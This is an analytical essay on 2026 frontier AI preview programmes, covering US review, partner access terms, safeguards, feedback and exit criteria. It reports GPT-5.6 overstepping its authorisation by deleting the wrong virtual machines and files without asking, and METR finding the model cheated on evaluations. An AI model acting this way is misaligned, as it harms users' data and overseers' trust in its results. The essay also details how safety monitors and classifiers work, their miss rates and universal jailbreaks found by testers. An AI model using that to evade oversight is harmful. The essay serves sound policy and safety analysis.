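Large developers gain most from the review framework being unpublished. By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted it published. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read it were large ones, and that open-source developers had largely not seen it. A company that knows the rules can plan a launch date around them, recruit partners the government is likely to accept and tell investors how long a review will take, while a newcomer has to guess.

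The reported exemption reduces this problem for open-source developers, who may never need a review, but it doesn't help a start-up that wants to sell a powerful closed model through an API. It also looks odd as security policy, because it would exempt some of the releases that are hardest to undo. A model's price is a poor guide to its danger here. Fable 5's demonstration of an exploit caused an international shutdown, although Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, could write the same code.

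The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order contains no criteria for being a trusted partner, so an organisation cannot properly assess whether it is eligible. Glasswing's invitations have the same weakness. The order does direct CISA to make AI security tools easier to access for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and to include covered models where appropriate, but these operators have no public standard to apply against.

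The government has good reason to keep the test itself secret. If developers knew the questions in the benchmark, they could train a model to look less capable than it is, and detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers. But these reasons don't justify withholding the deadlines, the list of exemptions or the criteria for partners.

A classified test also needs someone to check it. The Federation's proposal notes that the director of the NSA helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while government agencies would keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. The proposal would also have the National Institute of Standards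 and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does. Publishing these criteria would cost little and could start without revealing anything about the benchmark.

### Is the review voluntary?

On paper, the order creates no duty to submit a model and no penalty for refusing. Its defenders can add that the delays have been short and that developers were already cooperating. Anthropic, for example, had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years.

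They also argue that the danger justifies the attention. A company that restricts a model because it is dangerous should expect government interest. On the day the controls on Fable 5 ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for alarming Washington in April by telling it, in effect, that the company had built a cyber weapon, but he granted that there was "some truth to it".

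Critics say the result is in effect a licensing system. Conner uses the phrase "de facto" in his title, and The Next Web argues that the shutdown of Anthropic's models gave the order force. OpenAI received its request just after the government had taken this rival's main product off the market. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". His wording weakened the administration's case because it suggests that the model needed approval.

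The conditions attached to Fable's return are the best evidence for the critics. Anthropic must cooperate on protocols for future models, and the Commerce Department can reimpose the export controls if it doesn't. Refusing to take part in a review of its next model would therefore carry a legal risk for Anthropic, regardless of what the order says about licensing. OpenAI did not publicly accept any such conditions, but it cannot know that it would be treated differently.

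The arrangement is worse for developers than a licence in one respect, because a licence holder knows what it had to prove and can rely on the answer. Anthropic had its safeguards tested with the government before launch, and all the testers together spent thousands of hours on the work, but it lost its models three days after releasing them. According to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but saw "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in the episode.

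Foreign customers have even less assurance of continued access. Some European lawmakers described the US government's ability to cut them off as a "kill switch", according to Sobhan.

Anthropic has responded by calling for firmer regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, with a "durable, transparent process" for government involvement in releases. In the meantime, it has promised designated agencies early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. This promise covers more than the order, which applies only to cyber capabilities. But the access need only come before "broad release", so it could begin after a partner preview has started.

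Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. If both sides had accepted such a scale in June, the government would have needed to explain why a low score justified a worldwide shutdown.

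Congress could replace the present arrangement with formal approval. In December 2026, the AI policy publication Transformer described three major proposals, none of which is law, in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The law's definition of a release would then determine whether a developer needed permission to give a model to 20 partners, or only to sell it to everybody else.

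## What partners receive

OpenAI set the versions, safeguards, prices and terms of use for the 20 or so organisations in the GPT-5.6 preview. A developer can vary all of these, and its choices affect how closely a preview resembles the later commercial release.

### Access, versions and limits

Partners usually get access through an allow-list of the customer accounts whose requests the model's host will accept. In April, Mythos Preview was available on Amazon's cloud only to organisations on such a list. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), Amazon's account teams contacted these organisations, which could use the model only in the company's northern Virginia region. A partner that had to keep its code in Europe would have needed to get access another way.

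Google also uses allow-lists, but it gives the restricted version of a model its own name. When it opened Gemini 4 Carbon to all customers on 10 November, it released Gemini 4 Carbon for cyber to approved members of the Fairwind Program. The technical name of this version includes the word "permissive". Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe both versions as generally available, although most customers can use only the ordinary one. Separate names let an organisation reserve the permissive version for its security team and give the ordinary one to everyone else.

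The developer also decides which version partners get. On 21 October, Google Cloud began a preview of three existing OpenAI models, which tested Google's service more than the models. Customers got GPT-6.1 Sol, but they got GPT-6 Astra instead of the newer GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI had withdrawn it, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026).

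Outside evaluators may test a different version of the model from the one partners use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) includes results from SecureBio, which assessed the model's biology skills using a "railfree" variant, presumably one that refuses less. Partners using a model with all its safeguards may get different answers.

Developers measure usage in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Gemini 4 Neon for cyber can handle about a million tokens of input and output combined, roughly the length of several novels. Approved customers can reserve capacity in units of 345 tokens per second. Partners may also receive faster service. In June OpenAI announced that it would run Sol at up to 750 tokens per second on hardware from the chipmaker Cerebras, but only for selected customers while it expanded capacity.

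Partners who let GPT-5.6 operate a computer can write their own rules for when it must ask a person before acting, while OpenAI sets further rules for high-risk actions. If a partner connects the model to web search or other software, attackers can hide instructions in the text it receives. In OpenAI's tests of known attacks of this kind, Sol scored 91% and Luna just under 90%, so partners still have to limit what the model can access.

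### One request through GPT-5.6

Suppose an engineer at a partner company asks Sol to help find a flaw in the company's own web server, which OpenAI's policy allows. The engineer then asks Sol to combine several flaws into a complete attack, to prove that the server is vulnerable. OpenAI restricts such work to members of Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted security researchers and defenders, and the engineer is not a member.

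As a first safeguard, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited requests, including disguised ones, but the model does not always refuse them. On test prompts about the most severe biological risks, Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. It avoided needlessly refusing harmless biology questions in 98.9% of cases, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5.

If Sol starts to answer the engineer, activation classifiers may interrupt it. These are small systems that monitor the numbers a model computes internally as it generates text. OpenAI introduced them with GPT-5.6, for Sol and Terra but not Luna, and uses them in higher-risk cases. If they detect a suspicious pattern, OpenAI pauses the answer while a larger reasoning model reviews the conversation. OpenAI then either withholds the answer or resumes sending it, in which case the engineer notices only a delay. The patterns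 differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one.

A two-stage monitor also scans every conversation, whichever of the three models the partner uses. A fast classifier checks whether the text concerns cybersecurity or biological or chemical risks. If it does, a specially trained reasoning model classifies the answer using OpenAI's list of threat types and blocks it if the risk is too high. The engineer's first question would probably reach this second stage too, since it concerns cybersecurity, but the monitor should let the answer through.

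If the engineer repeatedly requests complete attacks, OpenAI may review the account, first automatically and sometimes also with a human reviewer. It may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the engineer apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. A partner that serves many people through one account can label each person's requests, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the rest. Google made similar labels generally available in November.

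In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases but only 81.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker would have to get past the safeguards repeatedly. But misses are not independent, because an attacker who finds a wording that works will use it again. The chance of getting five dangerous answers in a row past the monitor is therefore higher than the roughly 1 in 4,700 that independent misses at a rate of 18.4% would give.

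The more serious threat is therefore a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests without a redesign. OpenAI's automated search for such jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. The best jailbreak it found barely reduced Sol's abilities. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. This result shows that OpenAI fixed a vulnerability it knew about, but it is much weaker evidence about attacks its search did not find.

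OpenAI warned that these safeguards might also delay or block partners' legitimate work, especially during the preview, and said that this was part of what it wanted to test. It planned to use partners' feedback to reduce unnecessary blocks before the wider release. Its internal decision that the safeguards were sufficient applied only to the preview.

### Monitoring without blocking

Anthropic reportedly monitored requests from the vetted defenders using Claude Mythos Preview but did not block them. AWS advertised the model's ability to find vulnerabilities and demonstrate that an attacker could exploit them. Monitoring without blocking suits this work because a defender who wants such a demonstration sends much the same request as an attacker, so a classifier that blocks attackers will often block defenders too. Under GPT-5.6's restrictions for ordinary users, Glasswing's members might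 have spent much of the preview seeking permission to do this work, which was the reason Anthropic had invited them.

OpenAI kept the blocks on because its partners were testing a product meant for the public, and it needed to learn how often the blocks interfered with their work. Anthropic had no plans to sell Mythos Preview to the public, so it had less need to test how the model worked behind a public filter. It relied instead on choosing its users carefully.

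Relying on monitoring rather than blocking makes safety depend heavily on the choice of partners and on each partner's own security. Monitoring may reveal an intruder in a partner's account, but by then the intruder has some answers and can keep them. Blocking can stop a harmful answer before anyone receives it. However, a false alarm disrupts an honest partner much less under monitoring, because the work can continue while someone checks.

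Some vetted users get a mixture of the two. Members of OpenAI's trusted access programmes for cybersecurity and biology can get help with some dual-use tasks, which can serve both protective and harmful purposes, but OpenAI still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous requests. Anthropic has since taken a similar approach with its newer Mythos models. Its Red Team tier blocks some tasks that require Specialized Access.

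This mixture of monitoring and blocking is probably the better default for a preview with hundreds of partners. Monitoring alone is easier to justify for a few dozen organisations the developer knows well, but even they would lose little if the developer blocked requests with no plausible defensive use.

### What the contract permits

A contract may forbid partners to use the model in live services. In Google Cloud's October preview of OpenAI models, approved customers could use them for development and internal testing but not in production, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). Such a ban makes sense while the service can still change and partners have no uptime guarantee. It also limits the damage if a model does something unexpected. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users asked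 for in coding tasks, though it rarely did so. An unwanted change could do far more harm to a live payment system than to a test copy of some software.

The disadvantage of a production ban is that the partner's own customers cannot use the model. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the file-storage company Box wanted to offer OpenAI's models to its customers through Google Cloud. Under the ban, Box could only prepare to do so. Anthropic's first closed alpha was much less strict and let Quora offer Claude to the public. A production ban would also have been a poor fit for Glasswing, because its partners were already using the model to repair their software.

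#### Partner data

Google promises that prompts, context and outputs in the October preview will stay within boundaries the customer has designated, and that it will not use them to train foundation models. These promises do not commit Google to deleting the data. When the preview began, Google was still planning to introduce zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no copy of a request after answering it, and Confidential Compute, which protects data during processing. Digital Matters reports that neither Google nor OpenAI disclosed which of them operated the models from day to day. A hospital might accept the promise about training but still be unable to take part until it knew who could see its patients' records.

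Zero data retention is hard to combine with thorough monitoring. OpenAI reviews accounts for patterns across several conversations, and it cannot examine conversations it has deleted. The company says it is working with business customers on alternatives, including privacy-preserving detection methods and safety controls that customers run themselves. Until these work, a partner with strict confidentiality rules may have to choose between using the newest model and keeping its usual protections.

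#### Feedback and publication

Contracts can protect feedback less than other data. Google's (2019) general cloud terms for US government customers let them keep the rights to their data and applications, but allowed Google to use their suggestions "without restriction and without obligation to Customer". The clause is old and not specific to AI, but preview partners should expect a similar problem. A company reporting that a model misread its code may have to include the code, so it should settle beforehand whether that code counts as data or feedback.

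Trials of unfinished software often come with confidentiality terms, and sometimes with limits on publishing benchmark results. Developers can fairly argue for such limits, because the version a partner tests may differ from the one on sale a month later. Even OpenAI's scores for models already on sale can change slightly between system cards, because the company keeps updating the models. But a complete ban on publication would also silence a partner that found something dangerous. A fairer contract would let partners publish after a fixed period if they named the version they tested, and let them report serious safety problems to the authorities at any time.

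Evaluators can already have more freedom than that. METR, an independent group that measures how well AI models work on their own, had published a full report on GPT-5.6 Sol by the day the preview began. The results were awkward for OpenAI because the model had cheated so often that METR did not consider its main measurement reliable.

#### Changing or ending access

Developers also reserve the right to change or end a partner's access, as Anthropic does in its current rules for Mythos. A partner would therefore be unwise to shut down its previous model while the new one is still in preview. Access can also depend on which version of a model the customer uses. Google places the ordinary and cyber versions of Gemini 4 Neon under different sections of its service terms, so a security team that switches between them should reread the terms.

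### Who pays

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing. That would be about $2 million each if split evenly among the first 50 or so organisations. OpenAI published ordinary prices when it announced the GPT-5.6 preview and mentioned no credits.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | $5 | $30 |
| Terra | $2.50 | $15 |
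| Luna | $1 | $6 |

At Sol's prices, $2 million would buy about 67 billion tokens of output. A partner's bill depends heavily on how often it sends the same material. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text in a temporary cache, and a tenth of the normal price each time the model reads it from there. Without the cache, sending 200,000 tokens of code with each of ten questions would cost $10. With it, the code would cost $1.25 for the first question and 10 cents for each of the other nine, or $2.15 in all. The model's answers cost extra, and the partner has to ask its questions before the cache expires. The cache lasts at least 30 minutes.

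Credits suited Anthropic's preview because it was asking partners to repair software that many other people use, and volunteers who maintain open-source software could hardly have paid for the computing themselves. Charging the normal price suited OpenAI because it was preparing a product, and a partner that pays full price will soon notice whether the product is worth it. Credits hide that information. They may also make partners kinder in public, since few organisations want to criticise a company that is giving them millions of dollars' worth of computing.

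In the October preview on Google Cloud, customers could count their spending on OpenAI's models towards their existing spending commitments to Google, so some may have needed no new budget to try the models. Pogorelec suggests that the preview would help companies decide whether the results justified the cost. Neither Google nor OpenAI had published prices, so companies could only do this if Google told them the prices privately.

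A free preview can still cost customers money. According to Google Cloud, Google charges nothing for the limited preview of one of its tools for controlling AI agents, but customers pay the standard rates for the other products they use with it.

### What can leak

A leak of the weights is the hardest to repair because nobody can take them back. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked in 2022 after Stability AI shared them with researchers. Partners who only send requests never hold the weights, but a thief could still take them from the developer or from a cloud company that runs the model. OpenAI says it protects its weights by restricting who can reach them, controlling what data leaves its systems and watching for insider threats. Each additional host adds computers and staff to secure. Offering Mythos Preview in a single Amazon region may have reduced this risk, although Amazon did not give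 that as a reason.

Access is much easier to steal, because a working login or API key is enough. Once a developer notices intruders, such as the three people who reportedly got into Mythos in April, it can cut them off. Anthropic later required approved Mythos users to replace their API keys at least weekly, which limits how long a stolen key stays useful.

Partners' results may be worth more to an attacker than the model itself. A list of the unpatched vulnerabilities that Glasswing's partners had found would save an attacker the work of searching for them. If such a list leaked, the only remedy would be to patch the software faster than the attacker could use the list, because Anthropic could not undo the leak by revoking access to the model.

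Information about the safeguards can leak as well. OpenAI's public description of GPT-5.6's safeguards omits details that could help attackers, and the company shared some of its biological threat scenarios only with selected outside experts. But a partner can learn a good deal by noticing which requests the system blocks. If one of its employees found a wording that got through and passed it on, outsiders could use it as soon as the model went on general sale, unless OpenAI had fixed the weakness first.

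## What partners report back and how a preview ends

Preview partners mostly find ordinary problems, such as a contract summary that omits a clause, a patch that breaks something else, or a filter that blocks a harmless request. The developer has to make changes based on these reports before launch, sometimes within days, and then decide when to release the model to everyone else. Companies publish much more about how they collect feedback than about how they decide when to end a preview.

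### From a failed task to a fix

A partner usually begins by running its own benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known good answers, to compare the new model with the one it already uses. Its staff then try the new model on current work, which exposes problems that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, such as correct answers that are far too long.

Suppose the model deletes the wrong file while fixing a bug. Language models can respond differently to the same request, so a complaint that "it deleted a file" is hard to investigate. The developer needs the exact request, the model version, the tools the model could use and the partner's system instructions, which are sent with every request. It also helps to know whether the failure happened once in ten attempts or nine times. If the code is confidential, the partner may have to build a small artificial example that causes the same failure.

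The developer then tries to reproduce the failure and ranks it against the others. OpenAI has a rapid-response process for jailbreaks, in which staff reproduce each new one, assess and prioritise it, fix it, and add it to the company's regular tests. Those tests can catch the weakness if a later change brings it back. Product faults need a different ranking, based on how often they occur, how much damage they do and how many customers they would affect, so a fault that appears only in one partner's unusual codebase will probably wait.

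After making a change, the developer repeats the failed task and then its wider tests, because a fix often makes something else worse. For example, Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 interrupted routine debugging more often. A developer can count such interruptions, but partners can better judge whether they are tolerable, so partners need to rerun their tasks too.

A developer can fix every weakness reported to it and still have the underlying problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before the model went on general sale, often within hours. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response and worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak, but AISI expects more testing to turn up similar ones.

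### What can change within days

Filters are the easiest thing to adjust. A classifier typically scores how likely a request is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the threshold score at which the system blocks it. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also more innocent requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filter then tends to unlock harmless or borderline help rather than anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for the launch of Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

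A developer can change a threshold almost immediately, although checking the effect should take longer. Training a new classifier is slower. Anthropic trained and tested the one for Fable 5 within the 18 days between the US export order and its withdrawal.

System instructions can also be updated quickly if a developer finds a problem, which is partly why OpenAI uses them to tell GPT-5.6 when to ask a person before it acts on a computer. Instructions can also compensate for a fault in the model. OpenAI used cautiously worded instructions to stop earlier models from overwriting users' data, but trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without them.

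The biggest change a developer can make to the model itself in a few days is probably to switch to a different checkpoint, or saved version. If it has several, it can launch the one that partners preferred. But safety results for one checkpoint may not hold for another, so a developer that switches late must either repeat its tests or launch with results from a slightly different model.

Most learned behaviour takes longer to change. A model acquires its general knowledge and skills in pretraining, when it learns from a large body of text, and no developer will repeat pretraining because of complaints from a preview. A developer can add another round of the later training that shapes how the model behaves, but it then has a new model to test.

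OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 knowing about a fault: the model tended to go beyond what users asked for. In one case inside OpenAI, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). Sol could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the work running on them and removed files. OpenAI reported the tendency on the first day of the preview and again at launch, when it left the remedy to research on future models and advised users to supervise long coding jobs.

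OpenAI suspects that the model oversteps partly because it is more persistent than GPT-5.5. Persistence is also useful in a coding assistant, so hurried training against it could make the model worse in other ways. System instructions that urge the model to keep going make the problem worse, so partners can reduce it somewhat by leaving them out.

The published scores suggest that OpenAI did not retrain GPT-5.6 during the preview. Sol, Terra and Luna each had the same scores in July as in June, to three decimal places, on tests of handling biology requests safely and resisting instructions hidden in outside text. Either the models had not changed or OpenAI did not repeat these tests. OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna in August with the same set of safeguards, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*.

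### The early testers of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes partners' testing in more detail than most companies give. Only days before the public launch of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave a small group of customers access to what it calls "pre-production research models". Four of them described their work: Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers; the online shopping company Shopify; and bolt.new and Lovable, whose users build apps by describing what they want. These customers looked for faults and also had to decide whether they could offer the model to their own users on launch day.

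Harvey ran Opus 4.6 on BigLaw Bench, its benchmark of legal work, and had experienced lawyers try the model. It scored 90.2%, making it the first Anthropic model to pass 90%, and got full marks on 40% of the tasks. If every task counts equally, it averaged about 84% on the others. Anthropic would learn more about what to fix from those imperfect answers than from the overall score. One of Harvey's lawyers called an answer "smart and analytical", but engineers can't use that comment to improve the model.

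Testers at bolt.new didn't share their first impressions, to avoid influencing each other. The company's automated tests covered build quality, bug fixing, understanding of existing code, and visual design. Staff also built and deployed apps, and by the end of the first day they had filled a shared document with specific observations.

One bolt.new developer had a faulty chart that the previous model had failed to repair in at least five attempts. Opus 4.6 found the cause on its first try. The app was sending eight searches at once to HubSpot, a customer-management service, while other queries bypassed the code meant to limit the request rate. This is probably the most useful result in the account, because Anthropic could test later checkpoints on the same bug.

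Engineers at Shopify used the model in planning loops they had already built around Claude. Ben Lafferty had it translate a large code library from one programming language to another, checking the result against the original tests, and had little feedback to give. His colleague Paulo Arruda asked it to move something into a different menu, and was delighted when it added many details he had not asked for. Another customer might have reported those additions as a fault. OpenAI reports similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 as a fault, though its worst examples are more serious and involve lost data.

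Lovable ran benchmarks for design and complex tasks, and also did what its engineers call "vibe checks", in which they build apps to get a feel for the model's strengths and weaknesses. Alexandre Pesant, its engineering lead, went back to a side project about subway routes that earlier models had got stuck on, and Opus 4.6 got further than he expected.

Anthropic writes that testers' assessments "directly shape" the version it releases, and Arruda agrees that the company listens. Anthropic also writes that not all the feedback was glowing, but it does not name any change that resulted from the feedback. In a few days, partners could have influenced a filter, the system instructions or the choice of checkpoint, but not much else. The preview clearly helped these customers prepare their own products, but there is no public evidence that it improved Opus 4.6.

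### What testers stand to lose

All four companies also publicly praised Opus 4.6, and one endorsement came from bolt.new's vice-president of marketing. Partners have good reasons to be generous in public, because the publicity helps them too and the developer decides who gets the next model early. Even a few days of early access helps a company that wants to offer a new model on the day it comes out.

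Their private feedback is probably more honest, because a partner that does not report a fault may soon be selling a product that contains it. The bias mainly affects what everyone else learns. Readers of Anthropic's account learn about the chart that Opus 4.6 repaired, but not about bugs it failed to fix. bolt.new's precaution against testers influencing each other does not reduce this bias, because they all had the same reason to want a good relationship with Anthropic.

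Individual commentators face a similar conflict. *GPT 5.6 release*, by ndurner, lists Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes widely about AI, among the people with preview access to GPT-5.6. Early access attracts readers, so a writer who hopes for another invitation may unintentionally soften a bad review. This possibility isn't evidence that anyone did, but an early review deserves more weight if its author would have had access anyway.

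Amazon's report on Fable 5 shows that partners do record awkward findings, and also why some might hesitate to. The report led to the shutdown of Fable 5 for every customer, including those who used it through Amazon's own cloud. Amazon could withstand the shutdown, but a start-up whose only product runs on one model would have to think much harder before writing up a similar finding.

A developer could weaken this incentive by deciding who gets the next preview before it asks anyone for a testimonial. It can also take reports from people who have no special access to lose. Anthropic announced in June that security researchers could submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. It was also creating a team to monitor around the clock the main channels for such reports.

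### How the 2026 previews ended

Two of the three main previews in 2026 led to general release of the previewed model after 13 days, and the third never did. All three developers still ended up offering one service to ordinary customers and a more permissive one to vetted users.

| Preview | Began | General release of that model | What ordinary customers got | What vetted users got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
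| Claude Mythos Preview | April | None | Fable 5 in June, then its successors | Mythos 5 in June, then its successors |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July | Sol, Terra and Luna, with more conservative cyber safeguards | The same models, with fewer blocks on approved work |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 10 November | Carbon | Carbon for cyber |

#### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had hoped to reduce unnecessary blocks during the preview, but it launched GPT-5.6 with what it called a more conservative approach. Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than previous models' safeguards, and OpenAI acknowledged that this could hinder harmless users. The point was new among the headline findings in July, which suggests that OpenAI tightened the safeguards during the preview. But the tenfold figure compares Sol with older models, not with the version partners had in June,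 so it does not measure what changed in those 13 days.

The figure is also hard to interpret, because much legitimate security work is "potentially harmful". Ten times as many blocks could mean that OpenAI stops many more attackers, interrupts many more defenders, or both. Its tests on difficult cybersecurity cases do not show which. The monitoring system caught 80.6% of these cases at launch, down from 81.6% in the preview. Its score on users' prompts alone rose from 71.6% to 74.9%, while its score on the model's answers fell from 81.0% to 79.8%. These changes are small and go in both directions, which would be unexpected if the system had become much stricter. The extra blocks may mostly affect kinds of requests that these tests do not contain.

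Security testers probably influenced the stricter approach more than partners did. Besides AISI's repeated successes, OpenAI had findings from four private red-teaming organisations, which started work on 3 June, 23 days before the preview. Unlike ordinary attackers, these organisations could see how the classifiers labelled each request and read the monitoring model's reasoning. OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found, so the preview does not account for every improvement in the July safeguards.

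To limit the inconvenience, OpenAI gave users of ChatGPT and Codex an easy way to retry a prompt on a less capable model. This makes stricter filters easier to accept, because a wrongly blocked user still gets some help, while an attacker gets only the weaker model. Fable 5 had a similar fallback when it returned in July, but the system automatically sent blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. OpenAI mentions its retry option only for ChatGPT and Codex, so companies using the API would presumably have to build their own.

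OpenAI had to make a second internal decision before ending the preview. Its Safety Advisory Group considered a confidential report on the safeguards and made a recommendation. The company then judged the safeguards sufficient for general availability, not only for a preview. The technology news site The Decoder, citing Axios, reported that the Commerce Department also approved the launch after further tests.

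#### Gemini 4 Carbon

Carbon's general release was also limited. Consumers needed a Google AI Ultra subscription, which starts at $100 a month in the United States, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*. Even these subscribers had daily limits in Google Search. General release was therefore another stage in a gradual opening, with price now partly determining who had access, as selection had before.

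Two companies used 13-day previews, but that does not prove the length is right. Thirteen days is at best the low end of what Solaiman thought serious research on harms would take. But it is enough to adjust filters and let customers prepare, which may be all that OpenAI and Google needed from their partners.

#### Mythos and Fable

About two months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a different model, Fable 5, to the public. In the month before that launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic has kept Fable separate from the restricted Mythos models through version 5.2 because people could misuse Mythos-level skills to create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons.

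The split appears to make little difference to most customers. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. Security researchers would notice a much larger difference, since the safeguards target the work they most want help with.

However, the split protects the public only if people cannot easily get past Fable's safeguards. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic had decided the model without safeguards posed too great a cyber risk for public release. If users could easily jailbreak Fable, it could pose the same kind of risk. By 30 June Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, whereas AISI was finding them in GPT-5.6 within hours. This comparison is rough, because testers may have had more time or better access with one model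 than the other, but it is some evidence that Anthropic's extra weeks of work on safeguards were worthwhile.

Other models never reach a preview. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not intend to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos.

### The November pause

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive disclosed that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the pause as one of several voluntary steps towards a slower and safer industry. Anthropic paused releases because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The pause has delayed some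 launches and lasts until the classifiers improve.

Johnson's article confuses the pause in general releases with a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) makes clear that the two are separate, so the six weeks don't indicate when general releases will resume.

As Amodei worded it, the pause applies to general release, so Anthropic could still give a new model to selected partners. The preview would have to last until the classifiers improved. Partners could help by reporting legitimate requests that the filters block, but they can't easily show whether the filters stop criminals. Internal use before a preview can also be phased. Anthropic has delayed full use of one frontier model by its own staff while it strengthened its monitoring.

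### Does anyone publish exit criteria?

None of the three developers announced a test its model had to pass before the preview could end. OpenAI promised a wider release "in the coming weeks", Google promised one as soon as possible, and Anthropic was waiting for better safeguards. Partners could not tell from this how much time they had, or which of their findings might delay a launch.

Developers' safety frameworks are the nearest substitute. OpenAI's framework rates how dangerous a model's capabilities are, with Critical as the highest level. According to The Next Web, OpenAI delayed a model called Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity. It released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security work, because it judged that model to be below Critical. But The Next Web notes that the framework does not govern who gets access. Sol was below Critical both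 when its preview began and when it ended, so the threshold cannot explain why OpenAI gave access to 20 organisations on one date and to everybody on another.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the conditions under which it will release frontier models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi criticises the latest version because Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if another developer has already released one. Under this version, a competitor's launch could end a preview even if the model and its safeguards had not changed. The November pause suggests that Anthropic is willing to be more cautious than its policy requires. But Anthropic set the standard for its classifiers itself, without publishing a figure, and will also decide when they meet it.

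OpenAI was more open about its reasoning in 2019, when it published the credibility scores it used to justify releasing the full GPT-2. Critics could at least see the evidence and argue that it was weak.

Good exit criteria could be simple. A developer could commit to fixing every jailbreak above a stated level of severity and having the person who found it test the fix. It could limit how many of its partners' legitimate requests the filters may block. It could also leave the safeguards unchanged for the last week, so that partners test what customers will receive. If OpenAI made GPT-5.6's filters stricter near the end of the preview, its partners had little time to learn how they affected their work.

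Fixed criteria need not get in a developer's way when an unexpected problem appears, because meeting them need not force a launch. A developer that wants more time could explain why. Developers have a better case for keeping some details secret, such as the jailbreaks a filter still misses, but this doesn't justify hiding a limit on wrongly blocked requests, which would not help an attacker.

Amodei wants the law to set part of the standard. Ortutay reports that Amodei's proposals include blocking the deployment of models above certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Depending on how such a law defined deployment, a developer might have to meet the legal standard before starting a preview or before ending one.

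## What a small preview can and cannot detect

If no partner reports a serious failure during a preview, the developer has some evidence about how often the model fails, and can use basic statistics to estimate roughly how strong that evidence is. It is weaker than the number of conversations suggests, mainly because a small group of partners tends to use a model in much the same way every day.

### The rule of three

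Suppose a model has the same probability p of a certain failure in every conversation, and the conversations are independent, so a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. The chance that one conversation avoids this failure is 1 − p, and the chance that all n conversations avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

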